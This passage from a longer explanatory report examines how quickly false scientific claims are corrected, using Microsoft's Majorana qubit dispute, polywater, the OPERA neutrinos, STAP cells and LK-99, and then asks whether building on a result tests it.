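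Ivezic, who runs a quantum technology consultancy, describes Microsoft's reply in detail. He is not a specialist in this kind of physics and says he has never trusted the Majorana claims, but he presents the company's case fairly. Microsoft admits the error in handling voltages. It says the correction changes the gap by less than 5 microelectronvolts at more than 96% of the points on the maps, adds one small region in one device and does not affect the parity data. The region used for the main measurement still counts as gapped.

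Microsoft says that it used the protocol only to find promising settings, and that its evidence came from a different measurement, of the device's capacitance, or how much charge moves when the voltage changes. The capacitance jumped back and forth between two values, as it should if the parity was switching between even and odd, and it varied regularly with the magnetic field through a loop in the device. Microsoft argues that this pattern would have disappeared without a gap.

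Legg objects that Microsoft is using the later result to establish a condition that it should have confirmed first. That reasoning is valid in principle, because if only a wire with a gap can produce a certain signal, then the signal shows that there is a gap. But Microsoft has to rule out other explanations, and the disorder that Legg found in the conductance data makes that harder.

Even if Microsoft is right about the gap, ordinary states can also exist in a wire with a gap. If the protocol was just a way to find good settings, the 2025 paper contains little else to show that the state was topological. The reply therefore leaves Microsoft's public claim of a topological qubit without much support, though its defense of the parity measurement is stronger.

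Frolov, now at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks the paper has no scientific value and probably needs to be retracted, according to Howlett's *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft’s ‘topological qubit’ doesn’t hold up* (2026). Other physicists without ties to Microsoft are less severe. Anton Akhmerov of Delft called some of Legg's concerns "very much valid" but did not consider them fatal. Steven Simon of the University of Oxford was not certain that Microsoft is seeing what it thinks it is, but said "it looks pretty good".

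*Nature* is not retracting the paper, which GDN Online describes as central to all of Microsoft's later quantum work. That makes it more foundational for the company than the 2018 paper ever was. If the state in the 2025 device was ordinary, the longer lifetimes in Majorana 2 would probably be improvements to an ordinary state too.

### What is DARPA evaluating?

Responding to the critique, Nayak said Microsoft stood by its results. He pointed out that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had moved the company into the final phase of its quantum computing evaluation after looking at public and confidential data. More than 50 technical evaluators took part.

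DARPA's review was serious, and its reviewers saw data that Legg has not. But they were judging whether Microsoft's plan was credible enough to test, not whether Majorana modes exist or the qubit works. DARPA has also advanced companies with quite different technologies. Ivezic's *DARPA QBI Stage C* (2026) reports that Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ joined the final stage in October 2026.

The next part of the evaluation could be more informative. *DARPA is about to get close to Microsoft's biggest quantum gamble yet* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Microsoft has opened a research center in Maryland where DARPA will have on-site access to the company's latest hardware. Evaluators could ask for the second qubit measurement or choose the settings themselves. As of late November 2026, DARPA had published no final results, according to Savenko's Russian news report, *Microsoft заявила о квантовом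 прорыве, теперь американские военные проверят* (2026).

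## How did contaminated water sustain the polywater field?

Polywater was supposedly a thick, very stable form of water that chemists collected in fine glass tubes. The polywater researchers mostly reported what they saw, unlike Kouwenhoven's group in Delft, which had selected its data. The liquid was real, but its odd properties came from impurities dissolved in ordinary water. Several laboratories repeated the experiment and got the same liquid because they had repeated the contamination too.

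### Making polywater in a capillary

Nikolai Fedyakin, a researcher at an institute in Kostroma, northeast of Moscow, studied liquids in capillaries, which are tubes with a very narrow bore. His were about 0.003 mm wide, according to Penny (1990), in *Nothing but a Dirty Film?* Over a month, a separate column of liquid about 1.5 mm long formed in some of the sealed tubes, and it was denser than the water it came from. Fedyakin published this in 1962. Boris Deryagin, a well-known chemist in Moscow, took up the work and found a faster method. Rousseau (1992), in *Case Studies in Pathological Science*, describes the usual procedure:

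1. Draw out fresh capillaries from glass or quartz.
2. Put them in a chamber where the air holds slightly too little water vapor for normal condensation.
3. Wait a few days for liquid to appear inside some of them.
4. Let the ordinary water evaporate, which leaves a thick liquid behind.

The liquid was about 15 times as viscous as water. It hardened into a glass between −30 and −50 °C and boiled at 250 to 300 °C, depending on the account. Its density ranged from barely above that of water to 40% higher. A pure substance has one density at a given temperature, so the range could have been a sign of impurities. But Deryagin thought his samples were a new form of water dissolved in ordinary water, in which case a more concentrated solution would be denser.

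Polywater was always scarce. At a Canadian government laboratory, Manning, Adams and colleagues found liquid in at most 15% of the capillaries in any one experiment (*Polywater*, 1972). Slate (2013) describes a researcher who spent months drawing out a gram or two with a syringe. According to Time's *Doubts about Polywater*, the world's entire supply in October 1970 would hardly have filled a vodka glass.

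Most samples were too small for the chemical analysis of the time, so researchers measured what they could see through a microscope, such as how the liquid froze, expanded and bent light. These measurements did not identify what the liquid contained. Contamination also matters more in small samples, because a speck of dirt that hardly matters in a beaker can make up most of a microscopic residue.

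### The 1969 spectrum

Deryagin's talk at a conference in Nottingham in 1966 drew little interest, but it did interest Brian Pethica, who directed a Unilever laboratory in England. His group followed Deryagin's method and confirmed some of the liquid's physical properties in *Nature* in April 1969. Pethica warned that nobody could tell whether the liquid was a new form of water or an impure solution until larger amounts were available. His group's infrared and other composition tests had found only ordinary water.

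Ellis Lippincott, a spectroscopist at the University of Maryland, seemed to supply the missing evidence that June. Infrared spectroscopy measures which frequencies of infrared light a sample absorbs. These depend on the masses of its atoms and the strength of the bonds between them, so the pattern, or spectrum, can identify a substance. Lippincott and colleagues at the National Bureau of Standards reported in *Science* that their liquid's spectrum differed from that of water and matched none of about 100,000 others. Their tests found only traces of impurities. They concluded that the liquid was a polymer, a large molecule made of repeating units, and named it polywater.

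In ordinary water, each hydrogen atom is bonded to one oxygen atom and weakly attracted to another. Physics Today's *Spectra Suggest Anomalous Water is a Stable Polymer of H2O* reports that Lippincott's group proposed a structure for polywater in which the hydrogen sits halfway between two oxygens, in layers of hexagons or in branched chains. They estimated the strength of these bonds at 60 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 4 for the weak attraction in ordinary water.

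Two groups that were trying to make the liquid told the magazine that the paper gave too few details of the preparation. They also noticed that nobody had used a capillary for more than one sample, and suspected that something from the glass was getting into the water. Lippincott replied that fresh tubes were just convenient and that he saw no reason a tube could not be reused. Reusing the tubes would have been an easy test, because if the glass was the source, each new batch should have contained less of the strange liquid.

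### Theorists, the military and the press

Theorists proposed rings, chains, clusters and a star-shaped structure for the polymer. Their papers depended entirely on its existence, because without it there was no structure to explain.

Manning and colleagues showed how easily such calculations could mislead. They calculated that a ring of six water molecules, bonded as Lippincott had proposed, was about 157 kilocalories per mole more stable than six separate molecules. But they had stretched the bonds in the separate molecules to match those in the ring, which made the ring look more stable by comparison. When they arranged six ordinary molecules as in ice, these were about 70 kilocalories more stable than the ring. That result was not conclusive either, because the method was set up to favor the bond lengths of ordinary water.

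The US Office of Naval Research had already held a meeting on polywater for American scientists in February 1969. The CIA was monitoring Soviet work, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon was paying for research to get ahead of the Soviet Union, according to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020). Managers at Bell Labs wondered whether polywater had seeped into transatlantic telephone cables. In a letter to *Nature*, the physicist Frank Donahoe called it "the most dangerous material on earth" because he feared it could turn ordinary water into polywater on contact.

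Donahoe's fear was also a good argument against polywater. Deryagin believed polywater was more stable than ordinary water, and it seemed to form within days on glass or quartz. The chemist Joel Hildebrand pointed out that silica, the main ingredient of glass and quartz, had been in contact with water for millions of years. If silica helped polywater to form, there should have been no ordinary water left.

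### Char, heavy water and sweat

Denis Rousseau began studying polywater with Sergio Porto at the University of Southern California. A sample turned into black char when they aimed a laser at it. Water cannot char, so the sample probably contained carbon. Rousseau then moved to Bell Labs, where chemists skilled in trace analysis found that some samples were up to 60% sodium, with large amounts of chlorine and sulfate. Supporters of polywater accepted that Rousseau's samples contained impurities but said their own did not.

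There was already evidence against Deryagin's samples. He had given 25 of them to a Soviet chemist, V. L. Talrose, who found fatty substances in amounts comparable to the mass of the polywater. Deryagin answered that only those 25 were affected. Talrose's analysis dates from 1968, according to Penny, but it appeared in an obscure Russian journal and became widely known in the United States only when Robert Davis of Purdue University publicized it in September 1970.

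Rousseau's next test, which was harder to dismiss, used polywater made from heavy water. In heavy water, deuterium replaces hydrogen and has twice its mass. Two bonded atoms vibrate at a frequency of approximately f = (1/2π)√(k/μ), where k is the stiffness of the bond and μ is an effective mass that depends on both atoms. If the spectrum came from hydrogen moving between oxygen atoms, its main frequencies should have dropped by about a quarter with heavy water, but Rousseau found no change.

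Supporters could still say that this sample was impure. But if an impure sample gave the same spectrum as theirs, the spectrum was no longer evidence for a polymer.

In June 1970 Rousseau played handball, wrung out his T-shirt and evaporated the sweat to a gummy residue. Its infrared spectrum closely resembled that of polywater. He concluded that organic matter had settled on the freshly drawn glass, and published the comparison in *Science* in January 1971.

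By 1970, Lippincott had changed his mind. At a conference at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania that year, he said that impurities were a problem in his laboratory and that he had trouble repeating his results. At the same meeting, Deryagin refused to answer for results that were "bad and not by us".

Lippincott set out the case against the polymer in a report to the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), *Anomalous Water and Other Polymeric Materials* (Lippincott, 1971). Other researchers had made similar residues from liquids that do not form hydrogen bonds, and had made "anomalous water" on surfaces without silica. He also described how contamination had misled his laboratory again. A puzzling new spectrum came from a salt of an acid the laboratory had used two years earlier in unrelated work. Traces were still reaching samples through the air, even though the researchers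 thought they had taken every precaution.

Deryagin held out until August 1973, when he and a colleague wrote in *Nature* that impurities explained polywater's properties. By then he had done more careful analyses of his own. The impurities varied with the method of preparation but always included silicon.

### How fast the field grew and shrank

Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted 445 publications on polywater, including conference papers and reports:

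| Year | Publications |
|---|---|
| 1962–1967 | 35 |
| 1968 | 20 |
| 1969 | 55 |
| 1970 | 132 |
| 1971 | 129 |
| 1972 | 56 |
| 1973 | 13 |
| 1974 | 5 |

The number of polywater publications per year rose more than sixfold between 1968 and 1970, then fell by 90% between 1971 and 1973. The number of authors rose and fell almost in parallel, but Ackermann reports it only as percentages. Salon's review of *The Undergrowth of Science* (2000) says hundreds of scientists were involved, but gives no source. In 1969 and 1970, slightly more of the papers in major journals appeared in rapid-publication journals, such as *Nature* and *Science*, than in regular ones.

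Ackermann calls this pattern a failed information epidemic, in which an exciting paper draws in many researchers who leave once the finding fails. Bennion and Neuton had tried to describe the same literature with a model in which ideas spread like infections, and concluded that the model needed refining (*The Epidemiology of Research on “Anomalous Water”*, 1976).

The counts include papers by critics, so they measure attention to polywater rather than belief in it. They also don't fit Rousseau's recollection that nearly all research stopped once he published the sweat comparison, since about 46% of the publications date from 1971 or later. Some of these had probably been waiting to be printed, and by then much of the argument was about which impurity was responsible. Even so, the field took about two more years to wind down.

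### Why did replication mislead?

Almost anything that dissolves in water lowers its freezing point, raises its boiling point and slows its evaporation. In a weak solution, the freezing point falls by about 1.86 °C for each mole of dissolved particles per kilogram of water, so a freezing point of −30 °C would require about 16 moles per kilogram. The rule is only approximate at that concentration, but it shows that the liquid did not have to contain any particular substance.

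Laboratories could confirm each other's results even when their samples contained different contaminants. Rousseau and Porto found a lot of sodium and very little silicon, while Manning and colleagues concluded that their liquid was mainly a solution of silicic acid, which forms when silica dissolves.

The procedure probably also favored contaminated tubes. A soluble residue on a capillary's wall can draw water from air too dry for condensation in a clean tube, which would explain why only some tubes filled. Evaporating the ordinary water then concentrated whatever had dissolved. Mansfield (1971) found in *The physical properties of anomalous water* that the liquid columns changed length and melting point with humidity, much as ordinary solutions do.

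Careful cleaning did not prevent this contamination. Battelle's *Anomalous Water and Other Polymeric Materials* (1972), another report to ARPA, describes how researchers soaked about 500 glass tubes in purified water for a week at a time and needed 15 washes before they could no longer detect a residue. They concluded that most "anomalous water" consisted of substances extracted from the glass or left behind by the water.

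Manning and colleagues at first replicated Deryagin's work. Their liquid didn't seem to freeze even at about −40 °C, and round globules appeared in it as the temperature changed, as other researchers had reported. Had they stopped there, they would have added to the evidence for polywater, but they also put known solutions into capillaries for comparison. Sodium hydroxide showed a similar separation, although its particles were less round. They then passed water vapor through porous glass to make enough liquid for chemical analysis.

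Failed attempts to make polywater did little to correct the belief that it existed. Yields varied so much that a laboratory that produced none could blame its technique, as physicists later did when they could not reproduce Schön's devices. Lippincott's laboratory got a polywater-like substance in only three of one set of 12 experiments. A laboratory might also have failed because its tubes were unusually clean, but an empty tube did not show why the attempt had failed.

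The direct replications established that Deryagin's procedure produced a strange liquid. To find out whether it was a new form of water, researchers had to change something that would affect a polymer but not a contaminant, as Rousseau did with heavy water. Deryagin and Fedyakin had an early clue of this kind in 1962, when they reported that acetone also produced an unusually viscous liquid in capillaries. Acetone molecules cannot link up the way theorists later proposed for polywater, so something else must have thickened the acetone, and the same thing could have thickened the water.

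### Did science correct itself cheaply?

The Museum of Failure presents polywater as a reminder that science corrects itself. Polywater did much less harm than the heart stem cell work. Distillations puts the spending at "millions of research dollars", and Lippincott's ARPA contract was worth $103,340. No patients were at risk, and little research outside the field relied on polywater being real.

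Individual researchers also suffered modest losses. Diamond (2009), in *The Career Consequences of a Mistaken Research Project*, found that scientists who had written about polywater later received fewer citations than those who had not. He valued the loss at roughly $13,000 to $19,000 over a lifetime, and found no effect on whether they left university jobs. The loss applied to the critics, who corrected the error, as well as to supporters. However, scientists who wrote about polywater may have differed from the others in ways the comparison missed.

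The correction was also slower than it needed to be. Talrose had found the contamination a year before the *Science* paper, and chemists could have tried the heavy water test as soon as they had a spectrum to compare. Deryagin conceded four years after the *Science* paper, whereas physicists traced the OPERA experiment's faster-than-light neutrinos to an artifact within months. In 1981, Felix Franks, who wrote a book on polywater, still thought nobody had shown where all the silica in the samples came from, since quartz does not dissolve well enough to supply all of it. Penny suspects that polywater's bad name discouraged people from finding out.

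## Why were OPERA neutrinos, STAP cells and LK-99 settled within months?

Scientists resolved three later claims much faster than they had resolved polywater: neutrinos that outran light (2011), stem cells made with acid (2014) and a room-temperature superconductor (2023). Within a year of each claim, they had found the likely source of the false result. It was a loose cable for the neutrinos, a contaminating cell line for the stem cells and an impurity for the superconductor. They probably worked this quickly mainly because outsiders had access to the methods and the claims were surprising enough that people checked them at once.

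### OPERA's early neutrinos

Neutrinos are almost massless particles that pass through rock almost unimpeded. OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos from a beam produced at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, about 730 km away. It mainly studied how one type of neutrino turns into another. On September 23, 2011, the team announced that the neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have, which relativity does not allow. The trip takes about 2.4 milliseconds, so their speed would have been about 20 parts per million above that of light, according to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*.

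The OPERA team had searched for a mistake for months and asked other physicists to help. Hardly anyone believed the result. Amelino-Camelia (2012), in *Phenomenology of Philosophy of Science*, recalls that physicists put the odds against it at about ten thousand to one. Within 48 hours, physicists had pointed out in several papers that neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within a few parts in a billion. Those neutrinos had about a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so a theorist could still suppose that speed depends on energy, but only with a contrived law.

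The theorists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow soon argued that neutrinos travelling faster than light should lose energy on the way by producing pairs of electrons and positrons. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reports that ICARUS, another detector in the same beam, looked for such pairs and found none. Amelino-Camelia considered this strong evidence against OPERA's result but not proof, because Cohen and Glashow's calculation assumed a particular way of breaking relativity.

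Critics of the measurement itself mostly suspected the statistics. Each pulse of the beam lasted about 10,500 nanoseconds, and nobody knew when during the pulse a given neutrino had set out, so the team had to compare the shape of the pulses with the arrival times of about 15,000 neutrinos. CERN therefore sent a beam in pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, which let the team match each neutrino to its pulse. In November OPERA reported that 20 of these neutrinos had also arrived early. This showed that the statistics were not the problem, but the team had used the same clock and cables, so the new measurement contained the same artifact.

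### The loose fiber and the fast clock

A GPS receiver on the surface at Gran Sasso sent time signals through 8.3 km of optical fiber to OPERA's master clock underground. The signals took about 41,000 nanoseconds to arrive, and the team corrected for this delay using measurements from 2006 and 2007. When they measured the delay again in December 2011, it was 73 nanoseconds longer.

*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011, later corrected) traces the extra delay to a badly connected fiber. Less light than usual reached the device that turned it into an electrical signal, so the voltage took longer to reach the level that set the clock. The master clock therefore ran 73 nanoseconds behind. This gave every event too early a time, so the neutrinos seemed to arrive 73 nanoseconds before they did.

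A separate fault partly offset this one. The master clock ran fast, gaining 124 nanoseconds per second between resets, which came every 0.6 seconds, and this made neutrinos look late. A neutrino that arrived *t* seconds after a reset would have seemed early by about 73 − 124*t* nanoseconds. Together, the two faults produced an error of around 60 nanoseconds, according to Reich's *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* (2012).

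Physicists also worked out when the fiber had come loose. Muons, charged particles produced by cosmic rays, sometimes cross OPERA and then LVD, a detector about 160 meters away. *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) used 306 such muons to compare the two detectors' clocks. OPERA's clock had shifted in August 2008 and shifted back in December 2011, so the fault affected all the data behind the claim.

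The new measurements agreed with the speed of light:

| Measurement | Neutrinos | Early arrival (nanoseconds) | Statistical uncertainty | Systematic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA, before correction | about 15,000 | 57.8 | ±7.8 | +8.3, −5.9 |
| ICARUS, March 2012 | 7 | 0.3 | ±4.9 | ±9.0 |
| OPERA, corrected | 15,223 | 6.5 | ±7.4 | +8.3, −8.0 |
| ICARUS, May 2012 beam | 25 | 0.10 | ±0.67 | ±2.39 |

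The last row comes from *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012). On June 8, 2012, CERN announced that all four neutrino experiments at Gran Sasso had measured speeds consistent with the speed of light. The OPERA team had disclosed the two faults five months into the episode, which lasted eight and a half months.

CERN was only partly right to present the case as an example of how science should work, because outside scrutiny did not find the fault. Amelino-Camelia notes that nobody had suspected the faulty steps, and ICARUS published its timing result about three weeks after OPERA disclosed the problem. The physicist Matthew Strassler reasonably asked why the team had not done these checks before going public, since anyone who had measured the fiber again after August 2008 would have seen the change. OPERA's spokesman and its physics coordinator resigned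 at the end of March, after votes of no confidence won a majority but not the two-thirds needed to remove them.

### The acid bath

In January 2014 Haruko Obokata, a biochemist at the RIKEN Center for Developmental Biology in Kobe, Japan, and colleagues published two papers in *Nature* on what they called STAP cells ("stimulus-triggered acquisition of pluripotency"). Biologists could already turn ordinary cells into pluripotent ones, which can become any cell type, by adding four genes, but the process was complicated and inefficient. According to *Transient acid treatment cannot induce neonatal somatic cells to become pluripotent*, Obokata's method was to put spleen cells from week-old mice in mild acid for 25 minutes and then culture them for up to a week.

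The mice carried a gene that should make their cells glow green when they became pluripotent. A stronger test was to inject the cells into early mouse embryos, where pluripotent cells would grow into tissues throughout the body and produce an animal called a chimera. The papers reported that STAP cells did this.

Within weeks, readers found duplicated and manipulated images, and other laboratories had trouble repeating the work. RIKEN's *Report on STAP Cell Research Paper Investigation*, published on April 1, 2014, announced that the institute's committee had found misconduct in two of the six matters it examined. *Nature* retracted both papers on July 2, about five months after publication, according to Scientific American's *"Stress-Induced" Stem Cell Findings Are Retracted*.

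The retraction did not settle whether STAP cells existed. In the notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *STAP stem cell papers officially retracted* (2014), the authors said they were "unable to say without doubt" whether the phenomenon was real. *Nature*'s editors argued that neither they nor the referees could have detected the fatal problems, and that the errors readers first noticed did not undermine the conclusions. They have a point, since a duplicated picture does not show where a cell came from, but those errors led to the investigation that found the rest of the problems.

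### Where the STAP cells came from

The genetic evidence was clearer. The donor mice were supposed to carry two copies of a green fluorescent gene on chromosome 18. The stem cell lines reportedly derived from STAP cells had only one copy, in a different place, and an acid bath should not move a gene. The gene's position matched its position in mice and embryonic stem cells in the laboratory of a co-author, Teruhiko Wakayama. Akst's *STAP Confusion Abounds* reported other genetic evidence that some lines came from the wrong strains of mice.

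RIKEN researchers then sequenced the genomes of the surviving material and found that all of it came from existing embryonic stem cell lines, as Progress Educational Trust reported. The chimeras were real, but they had grown from embryonic stem cells. In December 2014, 11 months after publication, an investigating panel also concluded that the material came from embryonic stem cells and wrote that this "refutes all of the main conclusions of the two papers", according to Bioscience Technology's *Mystery lingers over STAP acid bath stem cells* (2015). The contamination was probably not an accident, so STAP may have been a fabrication as well as an artifact, but the panel could not determine who was responsible (Science News' *Contamination blamed in STAP stem cell debacle*).

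RIKEN also let Obokata try to repeat the work under close supervision, from July to November 2014. Aizawa (2016), who supervised the attempt, reports in *Results of an attempt to reproduce the STAP phenomenon* that the team injected clumps of cells Obokata had prepared into 1,051 embryos. They recovered 591, and none was a chimera. Some clumps glowed green, but most also glowed red, and Aizawa could not distinguish the green gene's signal from cells' natural glow. One limit Aizawa lists is that the team had no advice from Wakayama, who had made the original chimeras. Hitoshi Niwa, another co-author of the STAP papers, could not reproduce the effect either (Niwa 2016, *Investigation of the cellular reprogramming phenomenon*).

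In September 2015 *Nature* published the results of seven other laboratories' 133 attempts to make STAP cells. All the attempts failed, according to The Japan Times' *Seven labs worldwide confirm STAP cells cannot be reproduced* (2015). These failures would have been less convincing without genetic evidence about where the original cells came from. *Public Response to Scientific Misconduct* recounts that in September 2014 Charles Vacanti, a senior author in Boston, and colleagues had released a new recipe whose key step was adding a chemical called ATP. Aizawa says Obokata's group had used ATP more than any other treatment, although the *Nature* papers did not mention it. Defenders could therefore have said that anyone who followed the papers was missing an ingredient, but that would not have explained the original cells' origin.

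### The impurity in LK-99

In July 2023 a South Korean team reported that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at ordinary pressure up to about 378 K (105 °C). At that pressure, no material was known to superconduct above about 135 K (−138 °C).

The team published the recipe for LK-99, which needed only common chemicals, sealed quartz tubes and a furnace that could reach 925 °C, so other laboratories began making it immediately. In early tests, some samples behaved like semiconductors, while one group reported that its sample levitated over a magnet and another reported zero resistance at much lower temperatures. But *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (August 2023) found that nobody had reproduced the superconductivity described in the original papers.

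One ingredient of LK-99 contains copper and the other sulfur, so the recipe also produces some copper sulfide (Cu₂S). Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9&lt;x&lt;1.1) containing Cu2S*, noticed this impurity in the original sample and knew that its crystal structure changes near 400 K. They measured the resistivity (how strongly a material resists current) of pure copper sulfide. As it cooled from 385.6 K to 381.5 K, its resistivity fell from 13.7 to 0.006 ohm-centimeters, a factor of about 2,300. On a linear scale, 0.006 looks like zero next to 13.7, and the remaining resistance is visible only on a logarithmic scale.

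Zhu and colleagues then made two samples of LK-99, one with about 5% copper sulfide and one with about 70%. Resistance changed sharply near 370 K in both, but never reached zero. The change also happened at a higher temperature when they warmed the samples than when they cooled them. Such a gap is typical of a change in crystal structure, and physicists don't expect it when a material becomes superconducting. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the Korean team look for the same gap.

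Researchers still had to show what LK-99 does without the impurity. *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023) reports that the material was a semiconductor once the copper sulfide was washed out. In *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023), researchers who followed the published recipe got the same strange electrical and magnetic behavior as the Korean team. Their sample without copper sulfide showed none of it and was an insulator, with a resistivity above 10¹¹ ohm-centimeters. The two studies disagree about how poorly pure LK-99 conducts, but it did not behave like a superconductor in either. The likely explanation came within weeks of the claim, and the tests on purified material came within about four months.

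### Which differences from the slow cases mattered?

The table compares these three cases with the five slower ones. The ratings are rough judgments made with the outcomes already known. "Surprising" means a claim went against what researchers expected without breaking a basic law.

| Case | Cost of a retest | Recipe public? | Sharp predicted signal? | Against established theory? | Did others gain by refuting it? |
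|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA (2011) | High, but detectors existed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| STAP (2014) | Low | Partly | Yes, for chimeras | Surprising | Probably |
| LK-99 (2023) | Low | Yes | Yes | Surprising | Probably |
| Polywater (1962) | Low | Yes | No | Surprising | Somewhat |
| Schön (2000) | High | No | Yes | Mostly no | Little |
| Heart stem cells (2001) | Moderate | Mostly | No | Surprising | Somewhat |
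| Aβ*56 (2006) | Moderate | On request | No | No | Little |
| Majorana plateau (2018) | High | Partly | Yes | No | Little |

The cost of an experiment explains little on its own about how quickly its result was settled. Polywater took longer to settle than OPERA's result, even though it needed only glass tubes and patience, while OPERA needed a particle accelerator and a huge underground detector. OPERA's result could be retested quickly because rival teams already had detectors in the same beam.

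There is better evidence that a public recipe helps. Zhu's group had a likely explanation of LK-99 within weeks because it could make the material, whereas Natelson spent months on Schön's claims using settings that were probably made up. But polywater also had a recipe that chemists could follow, and they reproduced the contamination too. Some laboratories that made LK-99 also reproduced its impurity, but they avoided the same mistake by measuring the impurity separately and then removing it.

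Precise predictions made failure easier to recognize in the fast cases. For example, superconductivity requires zero resistance, so a resistance of 0.006 doesn't meet the requirement. But a precise prediction is useful only if other laboratories can test it and no ordinary effect produces the same result. Schön's superconductors and the Majorana plateau also came with precise predictions, but nobody could reach the conditions Schön described, and ordinary electron states can produce a similar plateau.

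The conflict with theory clearly mattered for OPERA. In its first announcement, CERN gave it as a reason to seek independent measurements. Aβ*56 and the Majorana plateau were close to what their fields hoped to find, so researchers had less reason to look for mistakes. Surprise wasn't enough to end a line of research, though. The heart stem cell results surprised cardiologists, and critics published failed replications within three years, but the idea survived much longer.

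It is harder to show that rivals' ambitions made a difference. *Neutrino Mistakes* (2019), by a member of the competing MINOS experiment in the United States, describes a burst of effort at MINOS to repeat its measurement of neutrino speed. But MINOS would have been just as famous for confirming OPERA's result, and its 2007 measurement had pointed weakly in the same direction. This suggests that scientists can gain from retesting a famous claim whatever they find. In the STAP case, the seven laboratories published more than a year after the retraction, so their paper cannot have caused it.

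A public method and a surprising claim are therefore the best-supported causes, because there is direct evidence of how each sped up the resolution. Counting cases adds little, because five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways and there are only eight cases. All eight were chosen because they were already famous, which leaves out false claims that nobody ever checked.

The period also matters, because all three fast cases date from 2011 or later, when researchers could post results and criticism online within days. Four of the five slow ones began earlier. The line between fast and slow is also somewhat arbitrary. Schön's major claims lasted about two and a half years and STAP took nearly one year to settle, a much smaller gap than the one between Schön and Aβ*56.

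The survival of the original evidence, which the table omits, may matter as much as any of the five differences it lists. OPERA's team could still measure the fiber, RIKEN still had STAP samples to sequence, and the Korean team's own data showed copper sulfide. Researchers could so explain how each false result arose, which is more convincing than a string of failed replications. Schön, by contrast, had deleted his data and thrown away his devices.

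### How much dependent work had time to form?

The OPERA result inspired more than 200 papers in six months, according to Amelino-Camelia. He says that even in an active area such as quantum gravity, a result that inspired that many in four or five years would be a sensation. Most of these papers probably did not depend on the result being correct, and some criticized it or showed how it conflicted with other measurements. Those that did depend on it mainly proposed theories to explain it, and Amelino-Camelia puts their number in the tens. The theorists mostly knew that the result was likely to be wrong, but they thought a tiny chance of contributing to a revolution was worth the effort.

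Correcting a surprising claim quickly may not prevent many of the papers written in response to it. Backović (2016), in *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing*, modeled how papers accumulate after a surprising announcement in particle physics. In the simplest version, the expected number on day *t* is *a*/*t*, where *a* is a constant, so the total after *T* days is *a*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*T*). By this formula, about 69% of the papers from the first 190 days, roughly how long the OPERA claim lasted, would appear in the first 30. If the error stood for three years instead, the total would be only about 30% higher than at 190 days.

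Backović fitted a slightly more flexible version of the model to nine announcements, including OPERA's. An alternative model in which interest fades faster often fitted the full data better, and it implies that a correction would prevent even fewer papers. But the model describes theorists, who can write a paper in days. Experiments and clinical trials take much longer to start, so a correction within months can stop most of them. Correcting the research on heart stem cells took years, and clinical trials began in the meantime.

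That probably explains why so little was built on STAP or LK-99. Five months is hardly enough time to plan, run and publish an extension study with mice. One clear example of work that depended on STAP is a commentary that *Nature* ran alongside the original papers. Its author, Austin Smith, retracted it the same day the papers were retracted, explaining that it had relied on their data. Much of the early experimental work on LK-99 tried to make and test the material, and those results are still useful as measurements of LK-99 and copper sulfide. A reasonable guess is that a few dozen papers depended on the OPERA result and far fewer on each of the others.

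## Does building on a result test it?

Researchers had little time to build on STAP cells or LK-99, but they built on the heart stem cell results for more than a decade. Work like this sometimes exposes a false result, as many scientists would expect, because experiments that rely on it should fail. But an extension study is a good test only if it would probably fail when the original finding is false, and only if other researchers hear about the failure and work out why it happened.

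### The argument from use

The argument that building on a result tests it has three premises:

1. If a foundational finding is false, studies that build on it will fail.
2. Other researchers will notice the failures.
3. They will trace the failures back to the foundational finding.

If all three are true, a finding that has survived years of use is probably correct, and there is little reason to pay for direct replications. This argument is a version of the wider belief that someone will eventually refute a wrong result. Ioannidis (2012) disputes that belief in *Why Science is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*.

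The best statement of the argument that building on a result tests it comes from scientists whom Peterson and Panofsky (2021) interviewed for *Self-correction in science*. They spoke to 60 of the 189 researchers who help the journal *Science* screen submissions. They call a replication "diagnostic" if its purpose is to find out whether a claim is true, and "integrative" if researchers just want to get a result working so that they can use it. The scientists said they rarely did diagnostic replications but often did integrative ones. A geneticist said that researchers seldom repeat someone's work directly, but frequently do an experiment that would show if the work was likely to be wrong. An economist said that important discoveries create a platform, and that people find out whether it is sound when they build on it.

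Peterson and Panofsky think that building on a result tests it in some fields but not in others. It works best as a test where laboratories share standard methods and materials and know which variables matter. Where they don't, a failed attempt to build on a result could have many causes.

Their evidence is what senior scientists say about their own fields, and some of these scientists may be too confident. One physicist denied that the Schön affair was a calamity for physics, because a fraud "cannot survive when the whole world is trying to reproduce you". Schön survived such attempts for about two years, and the failed replications did not expose him.

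### How much is one success worth?

A study that builds on a finding can succeed even if the finding is false. Injections of c-kit cells improved heart function in dozens of animal studies, although the cells almost never become heart muscle. Chemists who measured new properties of polywater got real readings from contaminated samples. Researchers with a small sample and several ways to analyze it can also find an effect by chance.

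A success is therefore evidence for the foundation only to the extent that it is more likely if the foundation is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the observed result if the foundation is true by its probability if the foundation is false. Multiplying the earlier odds that the foundation is true by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose the original finding has even odds of being true, and an extension succeeds with probability 0.6 if the finding is true and 0.3 if it is false. The likelihood ratio for one success is 0.6/0.3 = 2, so a success raises the odds that the finding is true to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

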